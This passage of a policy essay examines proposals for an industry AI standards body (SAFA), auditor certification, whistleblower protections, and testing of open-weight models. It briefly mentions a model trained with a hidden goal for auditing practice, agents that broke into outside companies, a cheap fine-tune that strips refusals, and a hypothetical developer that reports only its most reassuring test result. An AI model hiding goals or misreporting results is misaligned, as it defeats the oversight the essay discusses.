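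Kahn also cites SLCG Economic Consulting, which found that FINRA had given no firm its "restricted" warning label in the first year it could. SLCG thought at least 13 firms deserved the label. SLCG advises law firms that litigate over securities, so it may have an interest in finding fault, but it based its list on public records that others can check.

The standards body Hassabis proposes resembles FINRA more in who would pay for it than in what it would do. FINRA checks how brokers behave but doesn't approve each trade in advance. A body that had to approve every frontier model before release would work more like the FAA.

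### What an AI body would lack without a statute

Most of FINRA's powers depend on the law that makes membership compulsory. A group of AI companies that copied its committees and rulebook would still be unable to pass such a law.

| | FINRA | An AI body without a statute |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Nearly every firm that serves the public must join | Only willing developers join |
| Funding | A firm can't stop paying and stay in business | A member can leave and take its money with it |
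| Examinations | Firms must hand over records, and staff must testify | Members give whatever access they have agreed to |
| Discipline | Expulsion can close a firm | An expelled member can go on selling its models |
| Oversight | The SEC approves most rules and hears appeals | No public agency has to approve anything |

An industry-run AI standards body may find it harder to discipline a member whose fees it can't afford to lose. Suppose the body needs $200 million a year, members pay in proportion to their revenue, and the largest pays $80 million. If that company leaves after a harsh finding, the body loses 40% of its budget, and its managers will know this when they write the report. A brokerage firm can't threaten FINRA in this way.

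The SEC has explicit authority to delegate powers to self-regulators. Kahn calls it the only federal agency that does, but this overlooks the commodities regulator, which oversees a similar body for futures trading. Neither agency's authority extends to testing AI models, so a compulsory AI body would need a new law from Congress.

That law would also have to survive legal challenges. The Cato Institute describes Alpine Securities' case against FINRA, in which a federal appeals court concluded that FINRA probably couldn't expel a member through a fast-track process before the SEC had reviewed the decision. Expulsion would have put the firm out of business, and the court was unwilling to let a private body do that alone. The self-regulator that Congress created for horse racing has faced similar lawsuits. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) goes further, arguing that FINRA wields executive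 power without officers appointed as the Constitution requires.

The Alpine decision suggests a safer design, in which the private body tests a model and recommends blocking it, and a public official decides. But an official without the staff to question the recommendation would do little more than sign it. A proposal in Lawfare, a legal publication, would build the supervising agency around the part of CAISI that tests frontier models, separating that part from NIST but keeping it in the Commerce Department. The proposal concedes that any supervisor will follow the party in power unless agencies are truly independent.

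### How the public-private version stalled

The administration quickly took up the idea. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story, reports that the administration was considering an independent regulator that would vet models with industry input. According to Kahn, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan, which would have put the new body under the SEC. The details came from unnamed people familiar with the discussions.

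Supporters argued that a private body could keep up with AI better than the government could. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) says the model may be the right one because ordinary federal rulemaking is slower. A year earlier, the same outlet had published a case for abolishing FINRA.

The White House drafted an executive order. Accounts of what happened next differ, and all of them trace back to unnamed sources. According to 李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information, the order stalled because Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang openly opposed it. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, says the draft failed to win enough support inside the administration. Both could be true, since the two executives' opposition may have weakened officials'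 support for the order.

李 adds that the White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government stepped in further. The three were already talking by then, and The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reports that their discussions began before Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September. OpenAI publicly confirmed the joint work on 15 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), but most of what outsiders know about the project's design comes from anonymous sources.

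### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three companies planned to launch the body without government oversight by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA.

李 lists four planned functions for SAFA. It would support outside testing of models before release, set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents, spell out how developers should carry out their existing voluntary promises, and set qualifications for auditors.

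Spelling out old promises could be quite useful. At Seoul, companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and then wrote their own, often vaguely. SAFA could specify what a threshold for cyberattacks must contain and which test shows that a model has reached it. Two developers with the same test result would then find it harder to reach opposite conclusions about release.

A common rule on reporting incidents would also help. State laws leave out many break-ins that injure nobody, and SAFA could require members to report those as well. However, *AI風險丨谷歌OpenAI和Anthropic傳成立安全標準機構* (信報財經新聞, 2026), a Hong Kong summary of the plan, describes the safety standards as voluntary, and Stan notes that nobody has set out how SAFA would enforce them.

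The founders also haven't settled who can join or whether SAFA will test models itself. 李 reports that some members of the working group doubt that CAISI has the resources for the growing amount of testing and want to supplement its work. SAFA can manage with a modest staff if it only writes standards, but to run its own tests it will need computing power, secure facilities and many of the same experts that CAISI and the independent evaluators are trying to hire.

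SAFA's scope is also uncertain. It would set the benchmarks used to decide which models need evaluation. The working group reportedly doesn't expect the first round to include Meta or many open-weight developers, although their models could qualify later. If it left out Meta and the Chinese developers, SAFA would cover three companies that already test more than most.

The working group has discussed candidates for the top posts, including former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser. Possible scientific advisers include METR's founder, Beth Barnes, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. According to 李's summary, the group had not approached some of the people on the list. The field is small, so an adviser from METR would have to stay out of any decision about METR's own qualifications, and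 one from the OpenAI Foundation out of any decision about OpenAI.

Five days after The Information's story, Zuckerberg and Huang signed the White House accord. Its six signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, so their work now overlaps with that of SAFA, which doesn't include Meta or Nvidia. Hashim and colleagues note that in early December, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for standards to keep people in control of AI. But SAFA's three founders don't appear to have announced a launch date, a chief executive or a list of members.

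### Certifying auditors

SAFA's work on auditors has become more urgent since the six companies behind the accord each agreed to engage an auditor by 31 December 2026. Even if SAFA opens on schedule, it will be too late to certify these auditors before they start. It could review their work afterwards, but by then their methods may have become the standard that later auditors follow.

Besides checking an auditor's skills, security and independence, a certifier would need to inspect finished audits. Self-regulation in accounting failed at this step. Until 2002, large US accounting firms reviewed one another's quality controls. Arthur Andersen, which had audited Enron, received a clean review from Deloitte around the start of that year, weeks after Enron went bankrupt. A few months later, Congress gave responsibility for these reviews to a public oversight board.

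SAFA would have an even more direct conflict of interest, because the companies being audited would be paying the body that certifies their auditors. A strict auditor could lose its certificate for reasons that look technical. A certification panel with no developer employees would reduce this danger, especially if auditors could appeal to someone outside SAFA.

A certifier could test auditors by hiding flaws in models and seeing who finds them. In 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a model with a hidden goal and asked four teams to investigate it. Three teams found the goal, while the fourth, which had only black-box access, didn't. A certifier running a similar exercise would need to plant enough flaws to distinguish a good auditor, who finds, say, 80% of them, from a poor one, who finds half.

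| Test | Good auditor passes | Poor auditor passes |
|---|---|---|
| Find at least 8 of 10 flaws | 68% | 5% |
| Find at least 20 of 30 flaws | 97% | 5% |

The shorter test would fail about a third of good auditors, and the field has too few of them. The longer test works much better but costs more to build, and the certifier would need new flaws each time so that candidates couldn't learn the answers. Even then, it would measure only how well an auditor finds the kinds of flaws that someone thought to plant.

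Congress may make some of this work unnecessary. The revised FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act both rely on independent verification organisations, and the new regulator would presumably need a way to approve them. It could use SAFA's certificates as a starting point or ignore them.

### Five design problems

Vinh Nguyen and Elham Tabassi, who had both advised the US government on AI, wrote an article with Kat Duffy for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. They consider a FINRA-style body a reasonable idea and identify five problems its designers should solve before it opens.

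**Independence.** Companies that fund their own evaluators create the same conflict of interest as bond issuers that pay for their own credit ratings. Nguyen and colleagues doubt that a public majority on the board is enough to prevent this, because public members' outside interests can change. They propose that funders outside the industry pay for the standards that define "safe" and "tested", while developers pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering group that runs AI benchmarks. Public-interest institutions, such as the research organisation RAND together with a civil-rights group, would carry out the evaluations.

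The split is affordable because writing standards costs far less than running tests. Forty specialists at $250,000 each would cost $10 million a year, which a few foundations could cover. The proposal is less clear about who would pay for the evaluations. If developers pay, somebody else still needs to decide how much each evaluator gets.

**National security.** A body with early access to every leading model would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies, and it would sometimes discover things the government wants to classify. Nguyen and colleagues propose that a small group with security clearances use intelligence about real threats to improve the tests, without letting the government write them. They also want three levels of disclosure. If a model could help make a dangerous virus, the public might see a high rating for biological risk, the developer would get the findings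 it needs to fix the model, and only cleared officials would see the most sensitive details.

They want the body to agree on these levels before its first classified finding, because officials tend to classify more and more when nobody has set a limit. CAISI's recent silence about its research makes that a reasonable fear. Even with agreed levels, a developer may not be able to fix a weakness if the details it needs are classified.

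**Legitimacy.** Governments in Europe and Asia will hesitate to accept tests from a body that American companies pay for. Many people also worry about jobs, privacy and inequality, which tests for cyberattacks and weapons don't measure. Nguyen and colleagues would reserve seats for allied governments and public-interest groups, and set aside money for studying effects on people's rights. This would probably make the results more acceptable abroad, but it would also give a new body more to do, and it might do the urgent tests less well. Separate budgets would help prevent that.

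Evaluators now need the developer's permission to test each release. Nguyen and colleagues would put funding and access, including access to models that a company uses only internally, into the same multi-year agreement so that a developer couldn't quietly withdraw either. A developer could still withdraw openly, and a longer contract might not have stopped the two that reportedly held back new models from UK AISI in September 2026 at the US government's request.

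For staff, the plan includes stable careers, scholarships in return for a period of service, and conflict-of-interest rules for people who move between evaluators and developers. These rules could make hiring harder at first. A researcher who expects to earn much more at a developer may turn down a job that bars such a move for two years, unless it pays well.

**Measurement.** Benchmarks become too easy, test reports often leave out how uncertain the results are, and a model can change after it passes. Nguyen and colleagues therefore propose certifying a developer's testing process and its continuous monitoring instead of certifying a model once. They want the authority to say openly that its early results are provisional.

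This is hard to combine with Hassabis's second stage, in which a model must pass a test before release, because a regulator can't easily ban a product based on a provisional result. But under process certification, a company can follow a sound procedure and still release a dangerous model. A workable compromise might be to certify the process in general and keep a pass-or-fail rule for the few capabilities that testers can measure well, such as breaking into a defended network without help.

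### Who would write the rules

On 13 September, two days before OpenAI confirmed the plan, Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Gomez accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to who would write them. Cohere has signed the Seoul commitments, the EU code and the Paris Call, so he probably doesn't oppose testing itself.

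SAFA's founders could write rules that look fair but favour themselves. They could require a secure testing facility that only a large company can afford, or a monitoring system that works only when the developer runs the model on its own servers. An open-weight developer would fail the second requirement however safe its model was. 李 reports that some people in the industry have raised this worry about open-weight developers. Rules that shut out rivals would also increase the founders' antitrust risk.

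Hassabis answers that the rules would apply only to the most capable models. Start-ups and universities with weaker models would be exempt, and any organisation could become a "Frontier Lab" by building a model that meets the benchmarks. He told Axios that independent experts should hold most of the board seats, alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers. He also thinks companies would value the prestige of the frontier label.

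The exemption protects small firms from the cost of testing while their models stay below the threshold. Its long-term effect depends on how the body updates the threshold. Suppose the body requires tests for models that score at least 150 on some index when the best model scores 160, and a year later the best model scores 175. If the threshold stays at 150, many more companies have to submit their models. If the body raises it to 165 so that only the leading models need tests, a model that scores 155 is exempt, though it is as dangerous as it would have been a year earlier. Defences may have improved in the meantime, but the body would need to check that before raising the threshold.

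The promise of an independent majority on the board matters more, but it comes from Hassabis's July proposal, and nobody has announced that SAFA will have one. If the three founders choose the first directors and approve the first standards before inviting others to join, later members will inherit rules that are hard to change. Publishing the drafts and filling the independent seats before SAFA adopts any standard would answer much of Gomez's complaint.

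*Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader…* (Steele, 2026) draws a stricter lesson from finance, that self-regulators can play a narrow role but can't replace public oversight. On that view, SAFA could reasonably write test methods and a form for reporting incidents, while an elected government decides how much risk the public should bear.

### What made the nuclear industry's body effective

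The US nuclear industry offers a more encouraging example of self-regulation. In March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Later that year, the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company that ran a nuclear plant joined. Askell and colleagues contrast INPO, which inspects plants, with the chemical industry's weaker programme.

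INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. The team includes staff from other companies' plants, who watch operators at work and know what good practice looks like. INPO then rates the plant and shares the ratings with the industry's chief executives at a private meeting, where the head of a badly run plant has to face the others. It keeps its reports confidential, which encourages staff to speak frankly but prevents the public from checking its work.

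The companies had a financial reason to care about one another's plants. If an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, federal law makes all reactor operators contribute to the compensation. A serious accident could also turn the public and the government against every plant in the country. Most utilities at the time had a local monopoly, so a company could help another run its reactor better without losing customers to it.

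Peer pressure still wasn't always enough. For years, INPO had warned the owner of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania about poor management, with little effect. In 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, shut the plant after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company a scathing assessment of its management, and its two top executives soon left. INPO's criticism had much more force once the regulator had shown it would close a plant.

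Emergency shutdowns became much rarer at US plants in the decades after INPO's founding. It's hard to say how much INPO contributed, because the federal regulator also tightened its rules after 1979 and operators gained experience. But the case suggests that SAFA would lack some of INPO's advantages. SAFA's founders compete for the same customers, so a developer that helps a rival fix a model may lose sales to that rival. No regulator can yet shut down a developer that ignores SAFA's advice. The three bills before Congress in December 2026 would create one with the power to block dangerous models, but as Hashim and colleagues describe them, none would make developers share the cost of one another's accidents.

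## Staff, small developers, customers and insurers

Staff, small developers, customers and insurers seldom sign testing agreements, but they can determine whether one works. Auditors learn little from employees who are afraid to talk to them, and a large customer can refuse to buy a model that no outsider has examined.

### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into outside companies, employees of frontier developers published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They urged the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories on the first day, including staff of Anthropic,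 OpenAI, Google and Meta. The total reached 1,324 within days, according to Willison (2026).

The signatories wanted the tools to exist in case a slowdown became necessary, but they didn't ask for an immediate slowdown or for any particular test. A government can't tell when a slowdown is necessary, or whether a developer has really slowed down, without measuring what models can do. The letter therefore gives model evaluations some indirect support from people who know how developers run them.

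The open letter is weaker evidence of how freely staff can speak, because many of their bosses agreed with them. Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it. Zvi reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that OpenAI also endorsed the idea as a company and hoped to contribute to government-led work on such tools.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

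On 1 October, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Balesni had also worked on the case.

OpenAI said it had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It described a pattern of misconduct to Forlini (2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*) but gave no details and didn't link the dismissals to METR.

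Korbak, by contrast, said OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Korbak, Wang and Balesni add in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the company was still working out its internal policies during the investigation, and that Korbak tried to follow them as they stood at the time. Balesni had been working with outsiders on a cross-company commitment to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring. The letter says he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

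Another reason OpenAI gave Wang was that she had accessed an executive's email. Wang says the company had given her that access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. According to the letter, she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

Outsiders can't settle this dispute, because OpenAI hasn't published its evidence and the researchers have an obvious interest in their own version. A company can have good reasons to dismiss someone who mishandles secrets, even a safety researcher. But the dismissals can discourage other staff whichever account is right. An employee who doesn't know what Korbak did wrong can't know which conversations with METR are safe, and may have fewer of them.

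In a similar earlier case, OpenAI dismissed researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024, six months after he shared a brainstorming document with outsiders. According to *OpenAI 8 The Right to Warn*, he said the company told him it fired him instead of giving him a warning because of a separate memo he had written about security.

*OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty House Democrats asked Sam Altman on 31 October 2026 to protect whistleblowers. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) uses the dismissals as an argument against self-policing. Koch helps AI whistleblowers, so this isn't a neutral view, but the White House accord does rely on an internal team to check each company's controls. Such a team is much less useful if its members think they could lose their jobs for reporting a fault.

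### Permission and protection

Suppose an evaluator asks a researcher at an AI company how many times it ran a cyberattack test. The researcher knows that the company ran the test six times and reported only the most reassuring result. Two kinds of rule would help the researcher answer.

The company can give staff permission in advance through its contract with the evaluator. The contract could allow them to answer any question about the tests and hand over the logs, while listing the secrets that need a manager's approval, such as training methods. It should also set a deadline for that approval, because a short evaluation can end while staff wait three weeks for a reply. Korbak and colleagues ask OpenAI to write down how employees may work with outside safety organisations. This would also be in the company's interest, because clear rules make it easier to show that somebody broke them.

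Permission doesn't help when managers want to hide the other five results. The researcher then needs legal protection, which is much stronger for some disclosures than for others under current law. California's SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing serious safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to a public authority or to certain people inside the company. It doesn't extend that protection to reports made to independent evaluators. A researcher could therefore be better protected when calling the attorney general than when answering a question from an evaluator such as METR, which would often understand the problem faster.

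In a June 2024 letter, reproduced in VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*, current and former employees of frontier developers had already asked for a wider right to raise concerns anonymously with a company's board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protection focuses on illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. For example, leaving five test results out of a voluntary report may be legal.

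A law designed for model evaluations would protect employees who answer an accredited evaluator truthfully, even if the company had broken no other law. It would cover contractors and former staff as well as the safety team, because a contractor may have run the test. It would also override any confidentiality agreement that forbids the disclosure. The evaluator would have to keep the information secure, and the employee could disclose only what was needed to explain the problem, which would almost never include model weights.

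Employers can also punish a whistleblower while citing another reason. SB 53 partly addresses this. Once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove that it would have acted the same way without the report. Requiring companies to give written reasons for a dismissal would make such cases easier to judge, and would have helped both sides in the dispute at OpenAI.

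### What testing costs a small developer

Much of the cost of testing doesn't depend on a company's size, because every developer has to build a secure environment and pay people who can design difficult tests. Suppose a full programme costs $5 million a year. That is about 0.03% of the $17 billion that Anthropic took in during the third quarter of 2026 alone, but 10% of the revenue of a company that takes in $50 million a year.

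The simplest remedy is to exempt small developers, using a revenue threshold like the one in SB 53. But the exemption would also cover a start-up with little revenue that downloads a strong open-weight model and trains it further on cyberattacks, which costs a small fraction of what the original model did.

Shared facilities would lower each company's costs without exempting anyone. Suppose $2 million of the $5 million pays for secure computers and test designs that other companies could also use, and the other $3 million pays for work on the company's own model, such as running the tests and fixing the problems they find. If ten companies split the $2 million equally, each pays $200,000 of it. The total for the company earning $50 million then falls to $3.2 million, or 6.4% of its revenue.

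Some shared resources already exist. UK AISI gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations. The EU and its member states have put more than €220 million into test facilities for AI products in health care, farming, manufacturing and cities. They help small firms test products such as farm robots, but they aren't designed to assess whether a general-purpose model can help with a biological weapon.

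Sharing a testing facility creates new problems. A thief who got in could steal several companies' unreleased models, and a flaw in the standard test would affect every company that uses it. The facility could also become a bottleneck. If each evaluation takes four weeks and the facility can run two at a time, it can complete 26 a year, but ten companies with three releases a year each would need 30.

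If a government paid half of the remaining $3 million, the small company's bill would fall to $1.7 million, or 3.4% of revenue. Doing this for ten companies would cost $15 million a year. Taxpayers would be subsidising companies whose investors could often afford to pay, and a later government could cancel the grants but keep the duty to test.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, assign them to developers and fund the system with industry fees. If fees rose with revenue, large developers could cover part of the cost for small ones. But joining would be voluntary, and a large developer that expected to pay far more than the cost of its own audit would have little reason to join unless customers or regulators favoured companies that did.

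### Testing a model that can't be recalled

A developer can't recall an open-weight model, so the important tests have to happen before release and cover what the model could do after users modify it.

A developer can train its finished model to stop refusing dangerous requests, train it further on material about hacking or biology, connect it to search and coding tools, and test it again. It can then compare the results with those of models that people can already download. OpenAI did much of this in 2025 before releasing its gpt-oss models. Even after such retraining, the models performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its threshold for high biological or cyber risk.

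Testing only the original version of an open-weight model isn't enough, because its safeguards can be cheap to remove. A report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party examines Zhipu's newest open-weight model. An American developer had found that this model could build complete cyberattack tools by itself, at a level comparable to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the committees reported that an estimated $4,400 was enough to cut the model's refusal rate from about 95% to between 3% and 6%.

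Developers can make harmful changes to open-weight models harder. In 2025, researchers from EleutherAI, UK AISI and other institutions removed texts about dangerous biology from the training data of some small models. The models still lacked this knowledge through 10,000 steps of adversarial retraining, though they could use dangerous information that a user included in a prompt. Nobody can be sure that such protection will survive better attacks, so a developer needs a larger margin for error with an open-weight model than with one it can still change.

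Somebody also has to be responsible for modified versions of a model. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally takes on the provider's duties if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold would be 10²⁵. At $2 an hour for a chip that performs 400 trillion operations a second, $4,400 buys about 3 × 10²¹ operations, roughly 1/3,000 of the threshold. The rule exempts thousands of harmless small projects, but somebody who removes a model's safeguards would almost never reach the threshold. Only the original developer has a realistic chance of testing for that danger in time.

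### What open-weight developers fear

Supporters of open models argue that anyone can study, adapt and run them without depending on a few large companies. In July 2026, many of them signed an open letter that described the practice as part of a long tradition of improving existing technology. Anthropic didn't sign. According to Willison, it replied three days later that it had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", but warned that people could misuse powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks.

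A release rule could still, in effect, ban capable open-weight models. If a model must be safe even after users remove its safeguards, any sufficiently capable open-weight model will fail, while a closed model with the same abilities can pass because of its filters. Open-weight developers can reasonably call this unequal treatment, but the two kinds of release carry different risks. A fairer rule would consider how much an open model adds to what people can already download, and allow release when that addition is small. As with the EU code's exception for similar models, regulators would have to watch for small additions that add up to a large one.

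Strict rules at home could also push users towards foreign models. Williams (2026), in *China’s Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, warns that America's strategy of relying on frontier models may be losing ground to cheaper open ones. Some members of Congress want to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Testing could support both aims, provided American open models face tests as hard as Chinese ones do.

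### Downloadable models from abroad

A US regulator can't easily make Zhipu or Alibaba submit a model before release, and these companies' domestic pledges don't require them to halt a dangerous model. But it can regulate the American companies that use their models. The House committees found that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads over the previous year on the leading site for open models. DoorDash had made more than trivial use of 25 Chinese model families, and Airbnb ran its own versions of Alibaba's Qwen for customer support.

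Such use is hard to trace. Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its Cursor coding tool, on a model from China's Moonshot AI, and this became public only when an independent developer recognised the underlying model. The committees therefore propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. Their 12 recommendations also include systematic evaluation of Chinese models and a ban on using them in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

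The bill of materials is probably the most useful of these ideas for testing. If CAISI found a serious flaw in a Qwen model, it could warn every company that had listed the model, including those that had bought it as part of another product. Government testers can't stop the first release, but a quick test afterward could still limit the damage.

A ban based on nationality gives developers less reason to accept testing. If the US government will refuse a Zhipu model whatever its test results, Zhipu gains nothing in that market by passing. A rule that admitted models after a demanding evaluation would give Chinese developers a reason to cooperate. The committees answer that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in how these models behave, and some researchers did find that Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive subjects. This is a good argument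 for banning the models from a few critical systems, but a weaker one for banning them from every federal contract.

None of these measures would stop a criminal. The committees cite public reports that an attacker broke into several large South Korean financial institutions in autumn 2026, using an open-source hacking tool with a DeepSeek model. Such an attacker would not file a bill of materials, so only the developer's tests before release or better defences at the institutions could have helped.

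### What buyers require

Some buyers already demand evaluations. In April 2025, the White House budget office told US agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, meaning systems whose output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. An agency that can't inspect the model must test it another way, such as by sending it questions and studying the answers. Companion guidance on buying AI calls for contract terms that let agencies monitor and evaluate a product over time.

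These rules concern whether a system works for its intended purpose. A government-run hospital might check whether an assistant recognises urgent cases but has no reason to check whether the underlying model can write malware, and the two kinds of test overlap only a little.

In December 2025, the budget office added guidance on buying large language models. To keep political bias out of the models' answers, agencies must ask suppliers for documents such as a model card, and can also ask for evaluation results. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates many federal contracts, then proposed its own clause for language models, and contractors had until 3 August 2026 to comment on a revised draft, according to *GSA’s draft AI procurement rule has improved but needs further reforms* (Robles, 2026). *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*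 (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others objected to the clause's "unbiased AI principles" and to the possible exclusion of open-source AI. The government is thus willing to attach conditions to its purchases, but it has focused more on political neutrality than on dangerous capabilities.

In March 2025, a group of procurement specialists supported by the European Commission published model contract clauses for public bodies buying AI systems. The version for high-risk systems requires the supplier to manage risks and test the system before delivery. The clauses are optional, and they apply to a particular system rather than to everything a general-purpose model can do.

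Private customers have some power because many can change suppliers quickly. DoorDash told the House committees that it could replace Chinese models almost immediately in most uses, though replacing one embedded in a larger system might take up to six months. A bank that spends $50 million a year on AI could ask for an independent audit and expect an answer, but a dentist's office has to accept the standard terms.

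Large customers often ask instead for a certificate, such as one for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. An accredited auditor checks that the company has procedures for assessing and reducing risk. The certificate is useful to a buyer who can't inspect the company, but it doesn't show that a particular model passed a particular test. A customer who wants proof of that has to name the test in the contract and require a new result when the developer changes the model.

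### What insurers require

An insurer that pays for accidents has a reason to demand tests, and it can charge more for a model that performs badly. But so far, many insurers have preferred to exclude AI. In January 2026, Verisk, whose standard wording many US insurers use, introduced optional clauses that remove certain claims involving generative AI from general liability policies. One excludes claims for bodily injury and property damage as well as harms such as defamation. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for some other types of policy. An insurer that excludes a risk doesn't need to know how large it is, so these clauses create no demand for evaluations.

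A few specialists take the opposite approach. Armilla, a Canadian company, began selling cover backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London in 2025. It assesses a model first and can pay out if the model later performs much worse. A drop in a chatbot's accuracy from 95% to 85% might qualify. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a US start-up, links its cover to a standard called AIUC-1, which requires regular outside testing of AI agents for problems such as leaked data and harmful output.

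These policies show that insurers can make evaluation a condition of cover, but they mostly protect businesses that use AI, so their influence on frontier developers is indirect. If an insurer takes 20% off a $100,000 premium for using an independently tested model, the customer saves $20,000 a year. Even if the developer could collect that whole saving by raising its prices, it would need 250 such customers to cover a $5 million testing programme in one year. A large developer has that many business customers, but a small one may not.

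Disasters are harder to insure. Insurers set prices using past losses, and nobody has a useful record of AI-assisted pandemics. One faulty model could also cause losses at thousands of companies on the same day, so insurers couldn't rely on spreading the risk across unrelated customers, as they usually do. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks. That is less than a third of the $1 billion in damage that California uses to define a catastrophe.

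A law requiring AI developers to carry insurance, as US nuclear operators must, would force developers and insurers to deal with each other and give insurers a strong reason to inspect developers. But if the required sum were too high, insurers might not offer it, and the law would in effect ban every developer except those rich enough to set aside the money themselves.

### What the public wants

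Working with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that wants the US to lead in AI, Gallup surveyed 3,128 US adults in April and May 2025. Eighty per cent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development, while 9% wanted AI developed as quickly as possible with fewer rules. When asked who should test AI systems for safety, 72% chose independent experts, fewer chose the government, and fewer still chose the AI companies themselves.

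UK residents gave similar answers when the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed 3,513 of them in late 2024. Of those surveyed, 72% said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI. Nearly nine in ten thought it important that the government or regulators could stop the use of a product that posed a risk of serious harm, a power that neither CAISI nor UK AISI has.

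Exact poll percentages warrant some caution, because most people have never had to think about model evaluations and the wording of a question can greatly change their answers. In 2024, the California Chamber of Commerce polled voters on SB 1047, a state bill that would have required large developers to test for catastrophic risks. The question mentioned "state bureaucrats", job losses and possible fines of tens of millions of dollars for small start-ups. In that poll, 28% supported the bill and 46% opposed it. The AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, described the bill more favourably that summer and found that a clear majority of Californian voters supported it.

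The Gallup question is more balanced because it mentions slower development as a drawback of the rules. Most people still chose the rules. But their answers don't show how long they would wait for a better medical assistant to be tested, or how much more they would pay.
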